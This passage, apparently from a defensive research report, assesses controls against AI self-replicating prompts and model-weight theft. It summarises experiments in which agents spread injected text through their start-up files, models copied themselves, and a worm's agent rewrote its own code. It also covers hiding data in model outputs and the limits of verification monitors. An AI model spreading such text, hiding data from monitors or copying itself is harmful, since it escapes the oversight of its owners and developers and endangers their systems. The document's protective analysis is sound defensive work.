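A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number called a seed. A second computer with the same model, input and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. In the proposed system, the provider logs every input, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these and processes them with a trusted copy of the model. It checks whether each token is one the model would have picked, because hiding data in an answer requires changing at least one token.

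The match is never perfect, because processors add numbers in an order that changes with the load, and the order affects rounding. In the experiments, rounding could change the choice for about 2 percent of tokens. Anyone hiding data has to fit it into that leeway. If the verifier accepts *k* tokens at one position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is 0 bits for one token and 1 bit for two. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an answer of 1,000 tokens can hide at most 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text.

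This is a simplified case, and the measured limits are looser. The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. For the largest model, hidden data could take up less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry, and the system wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of legitimate tokens. A theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long, so stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

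The extra computation is reasonable because the verifier checks only a sample of the output, and it can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times faster than writing it token by token. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a service produces a billion tokens a day and the verifier checks a tenth of them, wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of those it checks, it will raise 100,000 false alarms a day. A single flag therefore proves nothing, and the security team has to look for patterns by user, by machine or over time. Rinberg and colleagues leave that analysis to each company.

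They argue that a theft lasting months or years may be pointless, since the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. That argument is good for commercial theft but weaker for self-propagation, because a replicator doesn't need to be the best model available. The models that have copied themselves in experiments were well behind the frontier.

The method also only detects theft, so someone must still block the traffic or investigate. Its guarantee holds only if the verification server and the logs are trustworthy and the weights can't leave by another route, such as a stolen disk or a developer's laptop. It's meant for a server that someone has tampered with, and gives no protection if the trusted model discloses the weights as part of its normal behaviour.

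### Tracing a stolen copy

Forensic watermarking helps a developer respond after weights are stolen. The developer makes tiny changes to a copy of the weights to encode a label, such as the date and the server that held the copy. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the developer can read the label, trace the leak and take legal action.

Brown and colleagues added a 128-bit label to a model in a tenth of a second on a data-centre GPU. After fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, a short run, they recovered the label without error. They marked only one layer and didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the label.

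A watermark would mainly help trace the first copy to the server it came from. Every later copy carries the same watermark, which identifies that original server but not the machines the copy passed through afterward.

### Why these four don't help with text or open weights

None of these controls stops a self-replicating prompt. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, and the message is small enough to fit under any practical cap. Checking the answers wouldn't help either. If an assistant copies a hostile email into a reply, the reply is the model's real output for that input, so the verification server would get the same result and pass it.

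These controls also stop mattering once a developer publishes the weights, because there is no access left to restrict or theft to detect. A watermark would show only that a copy came from the public release.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens any control that depends on updating the model or on its refusals. The remaining controls depend mostly on the owners of the machines and networks that a copy would have to use.

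### Training models to ignore injected instructions

The obvious place to start limiting self-replicating prompts is the model that reads them. OpenAI trains its new models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. During GPT-Red's own training, OpenAI rewarded it whenever an injection worked, and rewarded a group of defending models for resisting the injection and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6.

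OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. But the failure rate depends heavily on the attack. One family of injections worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time, and OpenAI says only that it works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 percent of the time. On several benchmarks for instructions hidden in web pages and developer tools, OpenAI reports more than 97 percent accuracy, so the failure rate could be up to 3 percent.

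These differences matter because, for a self-replicating prompt to die out, its copying rate has to stay below one divided by the number of readers. A rate of 0.05 percent is low enough for almost 2,000 readers, 3 percent for about 33, and 10 percent for fewer than 10. None of the published figures is a copying rate, since GPT-Red's injections were written to do other things, such as leak data. OpenAI has since begun training against self-reproduction too, which should lower the copying rate more directly.

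The figures also come from the same attacker that helped train the model, and a different attacker might do better. Success rates varied widely by attacker in an earlier test on GPT-5.1, where GPT-Red found a working injection in 84 percent of scenarios and human testers found one in 13 percent.

Some models already refuse to copy self-spreading instructions. In one set of experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues put such an instruction directly into an agent's start-up file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so an owner can't assume a more capable model is safer.

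Training a model to reject injected instructions protects only the agents that run on that model. It also does little to prevent weight copying. In the Palisade study, the experimenters themselves gave the instruction to spread, so the model had no injected instruction to reject.

### Written rules and warnings

Owners can't retrain a commercial model, but they can add rules to their agent's files. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules that OpenClaw users had published. The first required general caution, such as checking with the owner before acting externally. The second added a requirement to treat emails, web pages and other people's messages as data, never as instructions. The third also barred the agent from changing its own files at the request of an outside source.

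Without added rules, AgentWorm succeeded in 65 percent of trials on the four models in this test. Rules urging general caution reduced that to 55 percent, rules that also marked outside content as untrusted to 53 percent, and the strictest rules to 37 percent. The difference between the first two sets is well within chance, so marking outside content as untrusted added nothing measurable. The strictest rules helped, but with the five contacts per agent that Zhang and colleagues assume, a success rate of 37 percent still gives a reproduction number of 5 × 0.37 = 1.85. The rate would have to fall below 20 percent for the text to die out.

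The warning paragraph in the *Mind Viruses* experiments worked far better, making agents almost immune. It described self-spreading patterns of thought, and it still protected agents when the researchers tried to evolve new texts to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the affected one to remove the text from its own files.

The difference between 37 percent and almost nothing probably has several causes. The *Mind Viruses* agents ran mostly on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and spread their texts only by talking to each other, and the researchers say they did not optimise their search for persuasive texts. AgentWorm ran on other models and could also arrive as an add-on from a marketplace, where it succeeded half the time even against the strictest rules. The warning also named the threat, while the OpenClaw rules covered particular actions. Adding such a paragraph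 is easy for an owner, but nobody has shown that it protects equally well against a text like AgentWorm.

Agents were also much less trusting when the researchers told them they were on a social network. On a local imitation of Moltbook, the same search found no text that spread, partly because unrelated posts diluted it. Agents with a task to do also spread the text less, but mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass it on, which owners shouldn't rely on.

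### Protecting the files that an agent reloads

Written rules rely on the model under attack to apply them. A harness can enforce a limit without relying on the model, and OpenClaw already includes two ways to do this. One restricts which commands the agent can run. The other, a sandbox, runs all the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the agent's standing files when the session ends. The table shows how well Zhang and colleagues' worm spread against each.

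| Defence | Text saved in agent's rules | Harmful task ran | Text passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first defence, restricting commands, stopped the damage but barely reduced the spread, so nearly every affected agent could still pass on the prompt while showing no sign of harm. The last column alone makes this defence look as good as the second.

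The sandbox stopped AgentWorm because that worm has to save itself before it can spread, which not all self-replicating text has to do. When Zha and Wang switched off file-writing in one of their three harnesses, the text no longer survived between sessions, but agents could still pass it on. When they switched off messaging, the text survived between sessions, but agents could no longer pass it on. Only a minimal set of permissions stopped both, and it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

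Even so, the start-up files deserve the most protection. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, agents that had saved the text in their start-up file affected the next agent 55 percent of the time. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so only 17 percent of the time, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Those rates give reproduction numbers of 2.75 and 0.85 if each agent has five contacts. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that protecting that one file could determine whether a text spreads.

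Few owners seem to use these controls. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to connect to the agent, but a login doesn't protect against hostile text in a message the agent reads. Only 14 files came from active deployments, so the share of deployments with a sandbox could be as high as 19 percent. People who publish their settings also may not be typical.

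Inconvenience is part of the explanation. One owner reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and relaxed the setting. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default, which is sensible because few people change the defaults. They didn't measure what owners would lose, though. An agent that can't update its own rules is less useful to someone who wants it to learn.

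### Approval after reading outside text

Zha and Wang try to avoid that cost by restricting an agent only when it has been exposed to something risky. Their defence has four parts:

- The files that define the agent's identity and rules can change only through a signed update from outside the agent.
- The harness labels any file that outside text may have influenced, and won't load it into the model's input while the model can still take risky actions. Ordinary programs can still process the file.
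- The agent can propose new long-term memories, but a fixed program checks their format, source, scope and expiry date before saving them. It rejects free-form instructions.
- After the model reads outside text, the harness blocks risky actions, such as messaging other agents, or asks for approval. This lasts until the harness clears the model's context or something other than the model has checked the content.

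Zha and Wang prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot complete the cycle of saving hostile text, reloading it and acting on it. The proof has two cases. If the text comes from a file the agent wrote earlier, the harness does not load it. If the text comes straight from outside, the model reads it, but the harness blocks the risky action that would follow.

This control works only if the harness controls every such read and every risky action, and if its labels survive from one session to the next. Where an agent has direct access to the computer's files, the operating system would have to enforce the rules instead.

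The researchers tested the defence on one harness, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and didn't disrupt normal work. They haven't yet published how much it slows the agent, and they don't say how many trials they ran or how often it blocked something legitimate.

That last figure matters because an email assistant reads outside text before almost every reply. If it writes 40 replies a day and the owner spends 30 seconds approving each, that takes 20 minutes a day, about the burden that the OpenClaw owner gave up on. Tired owners also stop reading carefully. A reproduction number of 2 falls to 0.8 if they catch 60 percent of the copies, but only to 1.2 if they catch 40 percent, in which case the text keeps spreading. Requiring approval only for messages to new recipients would be less tiring, but would miss text that travels between regular contacts.

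### Who can shut it down

Once something is spreading, companies that provide a service it needs may be able to cut it off.

Model providers have the most control over self-replicating prompts, because a provider that recognises one can filter it out for all its customers at once. Suppose a provider blocks the prompt completely for a share *f* of all agents, and those agents are spread evenly through the population. The reproduction number *R* falls to *R* × (1 − *f*), so the spread stops if *f* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. That threshold is half of all agents when *R* is 2, and 76 percent when *R* is 4.2, Zhang and colleagues' figure for MiniMax.

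A single large provider might reach the first figure, but if many agents run on open-weight models that their owners or small companies host, even several providers together might not reach the second. Acting for everyone at once also helps because, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, owners who clean their agents one by one may see the text come back from agents that nobody has cleaned yet.

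A provider can also close the account of an agent that copies its own files, which stops the agent unless it can switch to another model. The provider cannot stop a copy of a model running on someone else's hardware this way.

Hosting services can switch off a rented server whatever is running on it, so they can act against both agent files and copied weights. They can do little about hijacked computers, where the owner or internet provider has to act. Hosting services can also remove some kinds of text. Two of AgentWorm's three versions relied on a stored copy, and deleting that copy would break every chain that pointed to it. When Zhang and colleagues ran their tests, the marketplace scanned add-ons for malware but didn't require code review. They recommend mandatory checks, publisher signatures and limits on what each add-on can do.

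Payment firms can limit only replicators that pay their own running costs. The self-funding copy in the earlier example earned $60 a day and cost $50 a day to run. If payment firms blocked a fifth of its income, it would earn only $48 a day and slowly run out of money. Blocking payments would not affect a self-replicating prompt, which runs at its victims' expense, or a worm on hijacked machines, which pays nothing.

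All of these firms may be too slow. As Matsuoka notes, a prompt that spreads quickly over many hops can move faster than people can respond, and there may be no central server to seize. OpenClaw prompts its agents about every half hour, so a text that makes one hop each time would make 16 hops in an eight-hour working day. With a reproduction number of 2 and enough new agents, the last hop alone would add 65,536 cases (2^16). Weight copying could be nearly as fast between well-equipped servers, though not on cheap devices.

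### Controls that help against both

Narrow permissions are the best example of a control that limits both routes, and an owner can set them without knowing which threat to expect. An agent that can't message strangers can't pass a self-replicating prompt to them, and one that can't install software or open connections to unfamiliar machines can't set up a copy of a model there.

These controls don't need to be perfect, because their effects multiply. In the earlier example, each affected agent's messages reached 20 others, 10 percent of those copied the text, and the reproduction number was 2. If narrower permissions halve the number of readers and better training halves the copying rate, the reproduction number falls to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Either change alone would lower it only to 1. At 0.5, a hundred initial cases lead to about a hundred more, instead of an outbreak that keeps growing.

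The same arithmetic applies to weights. Suppose a copy can reach 40 suitable machines and succeeds on 5 percent of them, which again gives a reproduction number of 2. If separating the network halves the number of machines within reach and patching halves the success rate, the reproduction number falls to 20 × 0.025 = 0.5.

Patching helps mainly against weight copying, because a worm that carries a model usually has to break into each machine. Patches need to be applied quickly, since the Toronto worm used flaws that had only recently become public. A self-replicating prompt doesn't need a software flaw, so the nearest equivalent to a patch is an update to the harness or the model. Ordinary software security still gives some protection against malicious text. Matsuoka lists a case in which a destructive instruction for AI agents got into an official release of an Amazon Q extension through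 a compromised credential. Better protection of that credential would have kept the instruction from reaching every agent that installed the release.

Separating networks limits how far either route can go from one compromised system. Guan and colleagues relied on it to contain their worm. They blocked all outgoing traffic by default and gave the test machines a local store of software packages instead of internet access. The worm's agent rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt, so they put every control on the host system, outside the virtual machines where the agent ran.

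That principle also explains much of the difference between the defences against self-replicating prompts. The sandbox works outside the model's control, while written rules sit in the same input as the hostile message. But a network rule can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones. If an assistant is allowed to email a colleague, it can send that colleague a self-replicating prompt, so separation reduces the number of readers but not the proportion who copy the text.

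The table shows what each control can do. The last two columns distinguish between weights that a developer still guards and weights that anyone can download.

| Control | Self-replicating prompt | Agent-file replication | Guarded weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to weights | No effect | No effect | Makes theft harder | No effect |
| Cap on a developer's outgoing data | No effect; text is too small | No effect; files are too small | Slows theft | No effect |
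| Checking answers against the model | No effect | No effect | Slows hidden theft | No effect |
| Forensic watermark | No effect | No effect | Helps trace the source | Identifies only the public release |
| Training against injected instructions | Lowers the copying rate | Helps only if outside text starts it | Helps only if outside text starts it | The same, and users can undo it |
| Written rules and warnings | Lower the copying rate, by very different amounts | Help only if the owner wants them | Little effect | Little effect |
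| Protected start-up files | Stop text from persisting there | Little effect; the agent can copy existing files | No effect | No effect |
| Approval for outgoing messages | Works if owners read them | Helps only if it also covers uploads | Helps only if it also covers uploads | Helps only if it also covers uploads |
| Action by model providers | Can block it for all their customers | Can cut off the agent until it switches models | Only before the weights leave | No effect |
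| Action by hosting services | Can delete stored copies | Can switch off rented servers | Can switch off rented servers | Can switch off rented servers |
| Action by payment firms | No effect | Can cut off its money | Affects only copies that pay their way | Affects only copies that pay their way |
| Narrow permissions | Fewer messages and readers | Harder to set up a new server | Harder to reach and move the files | Harder to install a copy |
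| Patching | Helps if it fixes the harness | Little effect if the agent rents its server | Fewer ways in to the weights and to new machines | Fewer machines to break into |
| Network separation | Fewer readers | Blocks unapproved servers | Blocks unapproved transfers | Fewer machines in reach |
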